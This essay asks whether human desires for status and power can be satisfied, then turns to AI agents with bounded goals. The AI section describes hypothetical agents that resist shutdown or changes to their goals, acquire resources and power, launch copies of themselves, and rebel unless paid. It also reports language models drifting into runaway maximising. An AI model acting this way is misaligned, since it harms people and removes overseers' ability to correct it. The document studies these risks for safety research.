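Anderson and Hildreth also tested how status makes people feel. They brought 226 students into the laboratory in groups of five and gave them invented summaries of one another's personalities and skill at recognising emotions. The students rated each other's status from these summaries. The researchers then told each student, falsely, that the group had rated their status either 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the others had averaged either 4 or 6. The students then answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life.

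Students with a 6 felt better if the others had 4s than if everyone had a 6. This difference was borderline, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 5% of the time. Students felt no better when everyone had a 6 than when everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth conclude that people wanted to be above others and did not value high status in itself.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The comparison between the two equal groups included about 113 students, enough to reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The students also believed that the ratings would help decide who led a later exercise. A rating of 6 gave a student no advantage in being chosen if everyone else had a 6 too, so the students may have wanted to lead more than they wanted respect. The effects were also modest, with a student's own status and the others' status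 each accounting for about 6% to 7% of the differences in wellbeing.

Still, the result fits the survey, because in both, many people preferred a group in which they stood out to one in which everyone had high status. A rise in everyone's status cannot satisfy all of these people.

### Neighbours' earnings and colleagues' pay

Erzo Luttmer (2005) studied how Americans' happiness varied with their neighbours' earnings. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy, especially if they socialised with those neighbours. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income.

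Neighbourhoods differ in many ways, however, and people choose where to live. Lotteries avoid this problem by making some neighbours richer at random. Peter Kuhn and colleagues found in 2011 that people were no less happy when their neighbours won. A neighbour's lottery prize may hurt less than a neighbour's higher salary because nobody takes winning as a sign of talent.

Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, ran an experiment at three campuses of the University of California. In 2008 a newspaper had put the salaries of all state employees on a searchable website. The researchers emailed a random group of employees about the site, then surveyed everyone a few days later. Nearly 50% of the employees who got the email had used the site, compared with about 19% of those who did not get it. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of those who visited the site because of the email looked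 up colleagues in their own department.

Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth. Most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter. The email led only about 28% of recipients to visit the site, so the effect on those who visited may have been up to 3.6 times as large.

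The email had no significant effect on employees who earned more than the median. They were no happier to be far ahead of their colleagues than just ahead. For those below the median, rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap. These employees seem to have had a limited wish not to fall behind, rather than an endless wish to get further ahead.

There are three reasons for caution. The better-paid employees may already have known roughly what their colleagues earned, in which case the website told them little. When Card and colleagues compared professors with the whole campus instead of their own department, those above the median became more satisfied, possibly because professors care more about their standing among other professors on campus than within their department. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, so the results may not apply to the rest.

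### Whether having status reduces the wish for it

Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020), in *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive*, found that people with high status wanted status more than people with low status did. If the wish for status worked like thirst, those who had plenty of it should want it less.

Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens (2020) reached a similar conclusion about social class. In a survey of over 1,000 Americans and another of more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions, those with higher class and income had a stronger desire for wealth. This could be because ambitious people are more likely to get rich, so the team also ran two experiments, which Wang describes in an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists. Participants imagined starting a new life in a society called Bimboola. The researchers randomly assigned some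 to be wealthy and gave them a choice of mansions, sports cars and luxury holidays. The others chose among shabby houses, old cars and outings such as half a day of window-shopping. The wealthy group then reported a stronger desire for wealth and agreed more that their wealth defined who they were.

Random assignment rules out ambition as an explanation for the difference. But participants had just spent several minutes choosing a mansion, so they may have wanted money because mansions were on their mind. They also had no time to get used to being rich in Bimboola, and their desire for money may not have outlasted the experiment.

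The questions also make it hard to distinguish wanting more from wanting to keep what one has. People completing a widely used scale say whether a position of prestige would please them and whether they care about their status among peers. A respected surgeon who wants only to keep her reputation could agree as strongly as a junior colleague who hopes to overtake her. Similarly, a rich person who says "I want to have lots of money" may already have as much as they want. High scores among people at the top therefore show that they still value status or wealth, but don't show that they want more.

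Other experiments suggest that a lack of standing or security can strengthen the desire for status. In one described by Scientific American, people who wrote about a time they had felt powerless offered more for status goods, such as a fur coat, than people who wrote about a time they had felt powerful. Hedrih (2026), in *New psychology study links relationship insecurity to the pursuit of wealth*, reports six studies in which making people anxious about their relationships increased their desire for high-status cars and houses. The effect grew when the researchers increased rivalry with others of the same sex and shrank when they reduced it. Christiansen (2026), in *The fear of being abandoned can drive us*, reports that the studies had over 4,000 participants in five countries. If people want status partly because they feel insecure, as Maslow thought, some of that desire should fade once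 they feel safe.

These findings do not necessarily conflict. An insecure person may want symbols of status to make up for what they lack, while a person at the top may care about status because they could lose it. Researchers could test this better by following people for several years before and after a promotion or a major prize, and asking them how much they would give up to rise further.

Jordan and Mahadevan (2026), in *Ego, Elevation, and Exclusion*, surveyed 528 Canadian university students up to three times, two weeks apart. Students who became more grandiose, meaning more arrogant and self-promoting, tended to want more status later. Students who wanted more status, or felt they had gained it, tended to become more grandiose. This could make the desire for status grow as people satisfy it, as Russell claimed of vanity. But the results depended on which questionnaire measured grandiosity,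 and a month is too short to show whether the desire keeps growing. Vulnerable narcissism, which combines self-importance with insecurity and withdrawal, was instead associated with a declining desire for status.

Inequality may raise the desire for status among people at every level. *Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2022) reports this effect in two experiments, with 321 and 596 people. Survey data on 141,477 people from 73 countries and regions showed a matching pattern. In more unequal conditions, poorer people were more likely to want to improve themselves, and richer people were more likely to compare themselves with others. A person's desire for status can therefore grow when inequality increases, even if their own position stays the same.

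### Why some people settle for a lower rank

In 2012 Cameron Anderson, Robb Willer and colleagues found that many people chose a middle or low rank in a group, especially if they thought they had little to contribute. These people still wanted respect, but did not think they needed a high rank to have it. Anderson and Hildreth object that the earlier research measured the rank people felt obliged to take, not the one they wanted. The objection is fair, but in ordinary life people also rarely choose a rank without thinking about what others expect.

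Seeking status openly can also lower a person's status. *Be careful what you wish for* (Choi and Anderson, 2024) reports five studies with 1,811 participants. In two of them, employees gave less respect and admiration to coworkers who seemed to want status, mainly because they thought them selfish. The link was weak, with a standardised coefficient of about −0.1 in both studies, and in the larger one it was stronger for women than for men. In an experiment, participants gave a hard-working colleague called Kevin or Katherine less status if they read that a desire for status lay behind the hard work. People therefore have good reason to hide the wish for status, so surveys may understate it. A person who stops competing openly may be protecting their reputation rather than showing that they have enough status.

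People can also look for a group in which they already rank high. Anderson and colleagues point out in their review of the status motive that what earns status depends on the group. Athletic ability earns respect in a sports team but not among engineers, and in one university research group, status depended on technical skill and not on income. A society with many kinds of group can therefore give many more people a high rank somewhere than a society with a single ranking could. This helps only if people care about the groups in which they do well, so a chess champion who wants above all to be rich gets little comfort from winning at chess.

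### Being first and staying first

A wish to be first can be satisfied, because no rank is higher, but the effort needed to stay first may have no limit. Suppose the best salesperson in a company sells 100 machines a year and her nearest rival sells 95. If the rival's sales grow by 5% a year, she will have to sell more than 121 a year after five years and more than 154 after ten to keep her rank. An observer who saw only her sales might think that no number of sales would ever be enough for her.

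The Association for Psychological Science's *For Narcissists, Social Status Overshadows All* describes a theory that people can satisfy the desire for status only briefly, because hierarchies keep changing and even those at the top must keep acting to hold their position. Hobbes made much the same argument about kings and power.

One could find out what the salesperson wants by watching what she does when her rival retires and nobody else comes close. She should work less hard if she wants only to be first, and carry on as before if she wants an ever larger lead. She might also start comparing herself with the best salespeople in the country, and then being first in her company would no longer be enough. None of the experiments on status has followed people who reached a secure first place, so they cannot show which response is most common.

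## The need for power as a measured motive

Tax inspectors can have power over people who do not respect them, so the wish for power need not be a wish for status. Psychologists have studied the wish for power separately for more than sixty years, mostly without asking people about it directly.

### Counting power in invented stories

The American psychologists David McClelland and David Winter doubted that people know their own motives, so they measured motives through the stories people make up. In the usual test, the Picture Story Exercise, a person looks at a picture for ten seconds and then has a few minutes to write a story about it. *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality* lists six commonly used pictures, including ones of two boxers, two women in a laboratory, and a ship's captain with a passenger.

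Coders then count the images of having an impact on other people. The coding rules come from experiments in which Winter exposed some people to charismatic speeches and others to neutral travel reports, then compared the stories the two groups wrote (Schultheiss and Köllner, 2021, *Implicit Motives*). Themes that count as signs of the power motive include controlling, persuading or impressing people and giving them help they did not ask for.

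Suppose someone writes this story about the captain.

| Sentence | Power image? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The captain steers the ship out of the harbour. | No | He controls a ship, not a person |
| He persuades a nervous passenger to stay on board. | Yes | He influences her decision |
| It turns out that they grew up in the same town. | No | Nobody influences anybody |
| Later he brings her a seasickness remedy she had not asked for. | Yes | He gives unrequested help |
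| They part as friends. | No | This counts towards the affiliation motive, the wish for friendly relationships |

The story contains two power images. Longer stories have room for more, so researchers score the number of images per 1,000 words. If a person's six stories contain nine power images in 600 words, the score is 15, whereas nine images in 900 words would give a score of 10.

Language models can now score texts for the need for power. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) describes models trained on 85,028 sentences. Their power scores agreed closely with human coding (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the models took less than 1% of the time human coders needed. Ring (2026), in *Motivational Computing*, still advises researchers to check the results by hand, because the models have trouble with idioms and metaphors.

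### How stable the scores are

Two trained coders' scores for the same story usually correlate above 0.75. The writers' own scores are less consistent over time, with average correlations between two tests of 0.71 after a day, 0.60 after a week, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. At 0.37, someone who scored one standard deviation above average would probably score only about a third of a standard deviation above it a year later. The test is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for judging one person.

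Scores also vary a lot from one picture to the next. The psychologist John Atkinson attributed this to satiation. He thought that expressing a motive in one story satisfied it for a while, as a meal satisfies hunger. Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008), in *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives*, reject this explanation, citing an analysis of a very large sample in which expressing a motive in one story did not make it less likely to appear in the next. They think that different situations arouse the motive in different people, so one person may see a chance for influence in a boxing ring and another on a ship. Because writing about power is different from having it, this dispute cannot settle whether real power satisfies anyone.

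### Why questionnaires give different answers

The power motive scored from people's stories is almost unrelated to the power motive they report in questionnaires. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 20 studies with 2,282 people and found a correlation of 0.038 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.131) after correcting for measurement error.

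The correlations between the story test and questionnaires were low not only for power but also for the wish to achieve (0.139) and the wish for friendly relationships (0.116). People have little reason to hide those two wishes, so reluctance to admit to liking power does not seem to explain the low correlations. The difference in format does not seem to explain them either. When researchers wrote a questionnaire using the same pictures and themes as the story test, its results matched other questionnaires but not the stories.

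Köllner and Schultheiss think that stories reflect how much pleasure a person gets from having an impact on others, while questionnaires reflect the person's values, goals and self-image. If so, a study that finds people have had enough power by one measure may reveal little about whether they have had enough by the other.

### Careers, wars and hormones

People with high power scores are more likely to reach the top of hierarchical companies, according to Schultheiss and Köllner. McClelland (2003), in *Power is the great motivator*, argued that the best managers like power and use it. But high scorers in leadership positions tend to decide without consulting subordinates and are vulnerable to flattery. They use power more skilfully if they also score high on self-restraint, which researchers measure by counting words such as "not". High scorers also place riskier bets, which may be a way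 of getting attention.

Winter applied the same kind of coding to the speeches of US presidents. Presidents with higher power scores were more likely to start armed conflicts and to be assassinated, and historians rate them more highly. This is weak evidence about the motive, since fewer than fifty people have been president and many had help with their speeches. Winter's method also picks up temporary arousal, so a president may score higher because he expects a war.

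Laboratory contests provide better-controlled evidence. *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* summarises the hormone changes that Schultheiss and others found in people with a strong power motive.

| Hormone | After winning | After losing |
|---|---|---|
| Testosterone in men | Rises | Falls |
| Estradiol, a sex hormone, in women | Rises | Falls |
| Cortisol, a stress hormone, in both | Falls | Rises |

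In women with a strong power motive, testosterone rose when they competed against another woman, whether they won or lost. In another experiment, people who scored high on the power motive were better at learning behaviour that led to victory and worse at learning behaviour that led to defeat. Low scorers showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that some people dislike beating others.

These results look more like encouragement than satiation. Schultheiss and Wirth (2018), in *Biopsychological Aspects of Motivation*, describe a theory that testosterone makes animals more ready to assert dominance when a rival challenges them. If the same is true of people, a win could prepare them for the next contest. But a hormone change after one contest cannot show whether years of winning make people want power more.

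### Influence and autonomy

In nine studies published in 2016, with participants in Europe, the United States and India, Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker, Floor Rink and Adam Galinsky examined what satisfies the desire for power. They distinguished influence (control over other people) from autonomy (freedom from other people's control). A manager may have both, while a self-employed plumber may have plenty of autonomy but little influence. Gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

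Leach, Weick and Lammers describe two of these studies in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, which recruited 205 Americans and 181 Indians online. The researchers randomly assigned people to remember a time when they had control over others, had no control over others, were free from others' control, or were under it. There was no neutral group, so if people who remembered freedom wanted less power than those who remembered being controlled, freedom may have satisfied the wish for power, or being controlled may have aroused it. Remembering freedom for a few minutes is also very different from gaining it.

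Leach and colleagues combined these data with an earlier study and a new experiment on 298 students. People who remembered having influence felt they had been much freer than people who remembered being controlled, by about 1.4 standard deviations. But they felt no freer than people who remembered lacking influence.

More influence may therefore help someone escape a domineering boss but do little for someone already free. A person who keeps seeking influence to feel free could be like the hungry animal drinking saccharin. They would have a point of enough, but more influence would not bring them closer to it.

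Having choices may also satisfy some of the wish for power. In *Power and Choice*, Ena Inesi and colleagues propose that power and choice both give people a sense of control, so lacking one increases the desire for the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* reports that people with plenty of choice strive less for power.

Lammers also surveyed highly educated readers of the Dutch publication Intermediair, about 1,000 of whom replied. Univers' *Power is not addictive* reports that managers below the top level wanted power as much as people with no management role did, while top managers wanted it less. By contrast, high-status people say they want status more than others do. Lammers thinks top managers want power less because they already have the freedom they were looking for. Top managers may also be older, or more careful about admitting ambition.

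The survey does not contradict McClelland's findings about managers, because he used stories and Lammers used a questionnaire. A chief executive could honestly say they want no more power and still enjoy using what they have.

### Paying for power over someone else

If people wanted power only for autonomy, they would not pay for influence that leaves their own freedom unchanged. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) tested this with 193 students at the University of Arizona. Each student and an anonymous partner started with $12.30. In each of 11 rounds, the student could pay up to $2 for the power to change the partner's earnings. At the lowest price, $1 bought the power to raise or lower them by up to $4. The partner had no say, whether or not the student bought this power.

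| Gidseg's name for the type | Share of students | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Raised the partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once |
| Benevolent | 28% | Raised them but never lowered them |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power no more than once |
| Malevolent | 10% | Lowered them but never raised them |

Most of the buyers seem to have wanted the power itself, not the result. Gidseg later offered them a choice between $12.30 each and the exact outcome they had paid for. On average, those who had bought power more than once chose $12.30 each between 74% and 99% of the time, depending on their type and the order of the games. Many students also paid for control over their partner's "points", which were worth nothing. On average, students left 24% of the range they had bought unused. They do not seem to have been paying for recognition, since it made no difference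 whether the partner would find out about their power.

When power was cheaper, students of every type except the selfish one bought more of it. If they had wanted only a fixed range of control, they would have bought the same range and kept the savings. But nobody could buy the power to change earnings by more than $8 in either direction, so the experiment could not reveal a limit above that. Some students may also have bought power because it was more interesting than another round with nothing to decide. Even so, the results are hard to explain if people want influence only to gain autonomy.

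### Power as a means and as an end

If people want power for autonomy, or for security as Hobbes argued, they could have enough of it once nobody could give them orders or threaten them. They might still never reach that point if their rivals kept getting stronger. Results from Lammers and his colleagues support the autonomy explanation, at least for self-reported desire for power.

People who enjoy influence for its own sake are not necessarily more likely to be insatiable, because a desire can keep returning without growing. Schultheiss and Wirth point out that even a glutton stops eating when full, but will want food again sooner than someone who enjoys it less. Similarly, a teacher who loves shaping young minds may want a new class every September without ever wanting a bigger one.

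Story scores measure how readily a person thinks about influence, not how much of it would be enough, so they cannot distinguish this teacher from a conqueror who wants one more country after every victory. A better test would measure people's desire for power before, during and after their time in office. There seems to be no such study. Term limits would suit one well because they force out people who might have preferred to stay. A former governor who had wanted autonomy might be happy running a small business alone, while one who had wanted influence would look for another position leading people.

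Even that study would reveal more about politicians than about most people. If one person in ten had a strong wish for power, and these people were ten times as likely as others to run for office, they would make up just over half of the candidates. Most people never seek high office, and about a quarter of Gidseg's students hardly bought any power even when it cost only a few cents.

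## Building AI agents with goals that can be satisfied

An AI agent is a program that takes actions to achieve a goal. Its developers can try to choose that goal, whereas nobody chooses how much power or money a child will grow up to want. Some researchers want developers to choose goals that have a point of enough.

### Why limitless goals cause concern

In the late 2000s the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any simple goal gives a rational agent a use for more resources. Suppose a robot's only goal is to win at chess. It cannot win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Extra computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire more, even if doing so harms other people. Omohundro compared such a robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess. He called subgoals like self-preservation and acquiring resources "drives", though not in Hull's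 sense, since they do not come from any deficit. An agent that ignores them achieves less of its goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is an agent that makes paperclips. If its score is the number of paperclips, two trillion are better than one trillion, and it never runs out of uses for metal and energy. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because an agent with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. It has a reason to seek power even if it doesn't enjoy it, because power helps it make paperclips.

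A limit on the goal looks like an obvious remedy, since an agent that has to make only 100 paperclips needs very little metal.

### Set points and diminishing returns

The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas and his colleagues propose giving agents several objectives, which fall into two kinds. In *Research agenda for training aligned AIs using concave utility functions* (2025), Pihlakas recommends a set point or target range for anything that can be harmful in excess, such as food or excitement. For resources, which an agent can gather ahead of time, he recommends diminishing returns.

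A simple score for a set point is

−(*x* − *t*)²,

where *x* is the actual level and *t* is the target. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals had a drive of the same shape. The score cannot rise above 0, so this is a bounded objective, meaning one whose score has a fixed maximum. For resources the usual choice is the logarithm, which has no maximum.

Suppose an agent heats a building and can sell any electricity it saves. It earns $100 if it keeps the building at the target of 20 °C, and another $100 for each degree it lets the temperature fall below that. Its total score is

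*V* = −*d*² + 10 ln(*m*/100),

where *d* is the number of degrees below the target and *m* is the money earned. The last column of the table scores the same outcomes with straight lines, so that each degree costs 5 points and each extra $100 adds 10.

| Degrees below target | Money | Temperature score | Money score | Total | Total with straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
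| 1 | $200 | −1 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5 |
| 2 | $300 | −4 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 5 | $600 | −25 | 17.9 | −7.1 | 25 |
| 10 | $1,100 | −100 | 24.0 | −76.0 | 50 |

With the curved scores, the agent scores highest at about 1.8 degrees below the target. The penalty grows with each degree, from 1 point for the first to 19 for the tenth, while the money from the tenth degree adds less than 1 point. With straight-line scores, every degree below the target brings a net gain of 5 points, so the agent would let the building freeze.

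Squared penalties also make an agent balance two set points. If food and water are each 10 units short and the agent can supply 10 units in all, supplying only food leaves a penalty of 100, while supplying 5 units of each leaves 25 + 25, or 50. If the penalty were the total shortfall, both choices would leave a penalty of 10.

Pihlakas expects set points to outweigh resources in most cases, because a squared penalty grows much faster than a logarithm. He therefore sees no need for a strict rule that set points always come first. But the outcome depends on the weights. If the developers of the heating agent gave money a weight of 1,000 instead of 10, the agent would score highest by keeping the building about 22 degrees below the target, and the building would freeze.

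### Agents in a small grid

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2025) tested whether agents can handle such goals, using eight simple environments they first described in 2024. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. In two environments it has to avoid dangers while looking for food. In three others it has to eat without overeating, leave enough food to regrow, or share food with another agent. In the last three it has to balance food with drink, in one of them while also collecting gold and in another while collecting both gold and silver.

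The researchers tried three standard learning methods (DQN, PPO and A2C), training each agent for a million steps. They also tested the language model GPT-4o mini, but only once in each environment. For comparison, they included an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. The table gives average scores per step for some of the environments. Its first row comes from a supplementary ninth environment, where eating more is always better.

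| Task | Random agent | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Eat to a set point | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Balance food and drink | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Balance both, collect gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Let food regrow | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
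| Share food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The DQN agents and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect at eating as much as possible, but no better than a random agent when they could eat too much. The handwritten rules show that a good score was possible. (The random agent did best with regrowing food only because it was slow to find any, which gave the food time to spread.)

Pihlakas and Pyykkö's results show that an agent's skill at getting more of something is a poor predictor of whether it can stop at the right amount. Trained agents can learn set points, as Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents did. Pihlakas and Pyykkö used off-the-shelf versions of the learning methods, and longer training or different settings might have helped.

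### Language models in long balancing tasks

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave language models tasks that required only one or two numbers in reply. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in 10 runs of 100 steps for each task. At every step, the model received the current levels and the reward for its last action.

| Task | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Keep one level near a target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
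| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both pushed one level far above its target in some runs |
| Divide up to 10 units a step between two resources with diminishing returns | Both tended to put everything into one resource |
| Harvest food that regrows | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |

The failures often came after a period of good balancing. In one run with two targets of 100, GPT-4o mini managed both levels well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one that was already too high and finished 227 units above the target. In another run, it added 15, 20, 25, 30 and then 35 units in successive steps. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the level was 10,984 above the target. Whenever a level was above its target, the correct action was to add nothing and wait.

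Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run of the resource task with fairly even splits, but by step 11 it was putting all 10 units into the same resource. It ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. If each resource has logarithmic value, the model still got about three quarters of the gain from an even split, so this failure was much less severe than overshooting a set point by thousands.

Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their results but did not prevent every failure. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini went from an even split to putting everything into one resource within six steps, and it was still doing so at step 100.

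Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates. They published the raw records and chose examples to illustrate the kinds of failure. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (2025), Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would mislead because failures start at different steps and runs that favour one objective cancel out runs that favour the other. These are good reasons not to average the levels, but a count of failed runs would avoid both problems. Pihlakas and his colleagues say the drift happens both "often" and "occasionally", so its frequency is unclear.

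### What might cause the drift

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window, and may lose track of instructions in a long conversation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that this does not explain their results. The failures began when the window was far from full, and each message contained all the information the model needed to choose its next action. The failures also followed regular patterns, and the models mostly succeeded with a single target over the same number of steps. Pihlakas and colleagues add that models rarely recovered once they had drifted. They also cite Vending-Bench, a test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. The models' breakdowns in that test had no clear connection with when the context window filled up.

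This is good evidence against a simple shortage of memory, but the models may still have used the record of the conversation badly. A language model's own earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so it may copy their pattern instead of following the original instructions. The series 15, 20, 25, 30 looks like counting in fives. In the run with the hint, GPT-4o mini's split went from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on to 0 and 10, where the series could go no further. A model could produce either pattern without any general tendency to maximise.

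Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider another explanation, that training has biased the models towards maximising one measure. If developers score a model by adding up linear rewards, the model can often do well by pursuing one and neglecting the rest. A later version of *BioBlue* favours the copying explanation, but leaves open why the drift appears only when there are several objectives.

If the models drift because they copy their past replies, they should stop drifting when they see only the current levels. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes this test, along with trials of other models and prompts. It also notes that the models carried on even after their rewards had become negative.

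Nobody seems to have published a repeat of BioBlue on newer models. The publication list of Three Laws, Pihlakas's research group, runs to July 2026 and includes none. Both models in the study date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

### The pursuit of certainty

Even an agent that never drifted from a bounded objective could be dangerous. Suppose an agent scores 1 if a box contains exactly 100 paperclips tomorrow and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing from making more, but it can never be certain of success, because it may have miscounted or a thief may come. Raising the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to its expected score. If nothing else affects the score, the agent would do any amount of harm to other people for that gain. Bostrom pointed out that such an agent would have a reason to keep recounting its paperclips, and it could use almost unlimited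 resources to do so.

The bound therefore limits the agent's use for paperclips but not its use for security. Hobbes's kings likewise needed more power for security.

One reply is to penalize the agent for effort. In the table, the agent has placed 100 paperclips in the box and estimates a 0.95 chance of success. It considers four precautions in turn and adopts those whose gain exceeds the penalty for the effort they take.

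| Precaution | Chance of success if adopted | Gain | Effort cost | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count again | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Lock the box | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Build a fortress | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.5 | No |
| Launch a copy of itself with no effort cost | 0.99999 | 0.00099 | 0.0005 | Yes |

The effort penalty rules out building the fortress but not making the copy, which then has every reason to build the fortress. The penalty also covers only the agent's own effort, so it encourages the agent to steal a lock if that takes less work than making one.

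Developers can also widen the target, for example by accepting 95 to 105 paperclips. The agent then has less reason to recount, because a small error would not matter. If this raises its chance of success to 0.9999, further work can add at most 0.0001, and even a tiny penalty for effort will usually make it stop. Without that penalty, it still has a reason to protect the box from thieves.

Defenders of set-point goals object that the example is artificial. A sensible agent would have many objectives, and building a fortress would take time and materials the agent needs for the others. And people who ask for 100 paperclips usually want to take them away and use them, so the task should end on delivery. Both points reduce the danger, but only for harms that some objective covers. If the developers forget to include the neighbours' electricity supply, the agent loses nothing by using it up.

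### Helpers, fixed targets and rivals

An agent might delegate the extreme work to a helper while it attends to its other objectives. Defenders reply that the agent should count any harm its helpers do as its own, and should launch only helpers whose goals can also be satisfied. That would solve the problem if developers could specify these requirements reliably. Pihlakas and Pyykkö plan to test this with an agent that can launch either balanced helpers or ones that maximise without limit, but they have not reported results.

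A set point can also give an agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose the heating agent maintains 20 °C and its owner wants to change the target to 25 °C. Under the current target, a building at 25 °C scores −25, so the agent would score higher by preventing the change. Pihlakas argues that bounded goals make each change less important and the agent easier to correct. But the squared penalty limits only how high the score can go, not how low. Under the old target, a 10-degree change lowers the score by 100 points, and a 20-degree change lowers it by 400.

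For the same reason, other people could manipulate the agent by threatening to push one of its levels far out of range. Pihlakas lists this among the risks of his proposal in his research agenda. He also warns that if the developers choose an impossible target, the agent may do serious damage trying to reach it.

Agents that never stop accumulating resources may also outgrow those that do. Suppose two agents each start with 100 units of resources. One stops at 200, and the other doubles its holdings every year. After ten years, the second has 102,400 units. Pihlakas accepts that if other developers build agents without limits, those agents might dominate the ones he recommends. An agent with modest goals might then need to accumulate resources to defend itself.

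### Limits on the search for plans

Other proposals limit how hard an agent looks for the best plan. A satisficing agent accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 0.95 chance of success, and has no reason to raise the chance further. But this rule does not favour mild plans over extreme ones. Buying a box of paperclips meets the threshold, but so does taking over a factory or launching a helper that maximises without limit.

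Jessica Taylor's quantilizer restricts the choice more carefully. It starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those a human worker might produce, ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction, *q*. If there are 1,000 equally likely plans and one is disastrous, a worker who picks at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% chooses among 100 plans, so its chance of disaster is at most 1 in 100. In general, quantilizing multiplies the risk by no more than 1/*q*.

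A maximiser would always choose a disastrous plan if it scored highest. But a quantilizer is safe only if the original range of plans is safe, and even small risks add up over many choices. If each choice carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 choices is 63%. Lowering *q* yields better plans but raises the risk. A quantilizer also has no point of enough, since the score that ranks its plans may still rise without limit.

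### Paying an agent to cooperate

Thornley and MacAskill (2026) suggest that people could avoid catastrophe by paying badly aligned agents to cooperate, provided that the agents are sufficiently averse to risk. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an agent that would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5. A formula that produces both choices is

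*u* = 1 − e^(−0.01*x*),

where *x* is the number of dollars and *u* is their value to the agent. The value rises towards a ceiling of 1 without reaching it, so a vast fortune is worth hardly more to the agent than $1,000.

Suppose rebellion would bring the agent $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The table gives the guaranteed payment that the agent would value as much as the attempt.

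| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Equally good payment |
|---|---|
| 50% | $69 |
| 90% | $230 |
| 99% | $461 |
| 99.9% | $691 |

An agent that valued every dollar equally would need $500 billion in the first row. Payments can therefore be cheap even when the agent has no point of enough. But if rebellion is certain to succeed, they are no longer cheap, because the agent would want as much as it could take. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, defenders of the proposal accept that it may fail for agents powerful enough to be almost certain to win.

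A reader there worried that payments would also remove the warning that a failed rebellion might give. One reply was that a paid agent could itself provide the warning by revealing evidence that it or other agents were badly aligned. The agent would also have to believe that people would keep their promise to pay.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports that training with a written description of the desired character made agents more risk-averse, and that this method worked as well as or better than other training methods. The training also changed other behaviour relevant to safety, so developers would need to check more than the agents' attitude to money.

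Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes satisfying an AI's unintended goals when doing so takes few resources. Its main example is an AI that mostly wants to help but also wants high scores, and therefore does careless safety research that looks good to a grader. If developers gave it the high score regardless of its work, it might concentrate on doing the research well. Redwood Research still regards preventing unintended goals as the first line of defence. The proposal would work best if the wish for a high score had a point of enough, which developers would have to test.

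### How far the comparison with people holds

Pihlakas supports his proposal by comparing AI agents to living things, which have survived by balancing many needs and seldom pursue one at the expense of all the others. The comparison is strongest for food, water and temperature, where too much does direct harm. He does not extend it to resources an agent can store, which he thinks have no natural upper limit.

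That exception matters because a single limitless goal is enough to make an agent insatiable. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, uses people as an example. A person wants only so much oxygen, but would probably accept an easy chance to become much richer and might keep improving the world as long as that was easy. The heating agent is also insatiable, because at any given temperature, doubling its money adds 6.9 points to its score, whether it starts with $100 or $1 billion.

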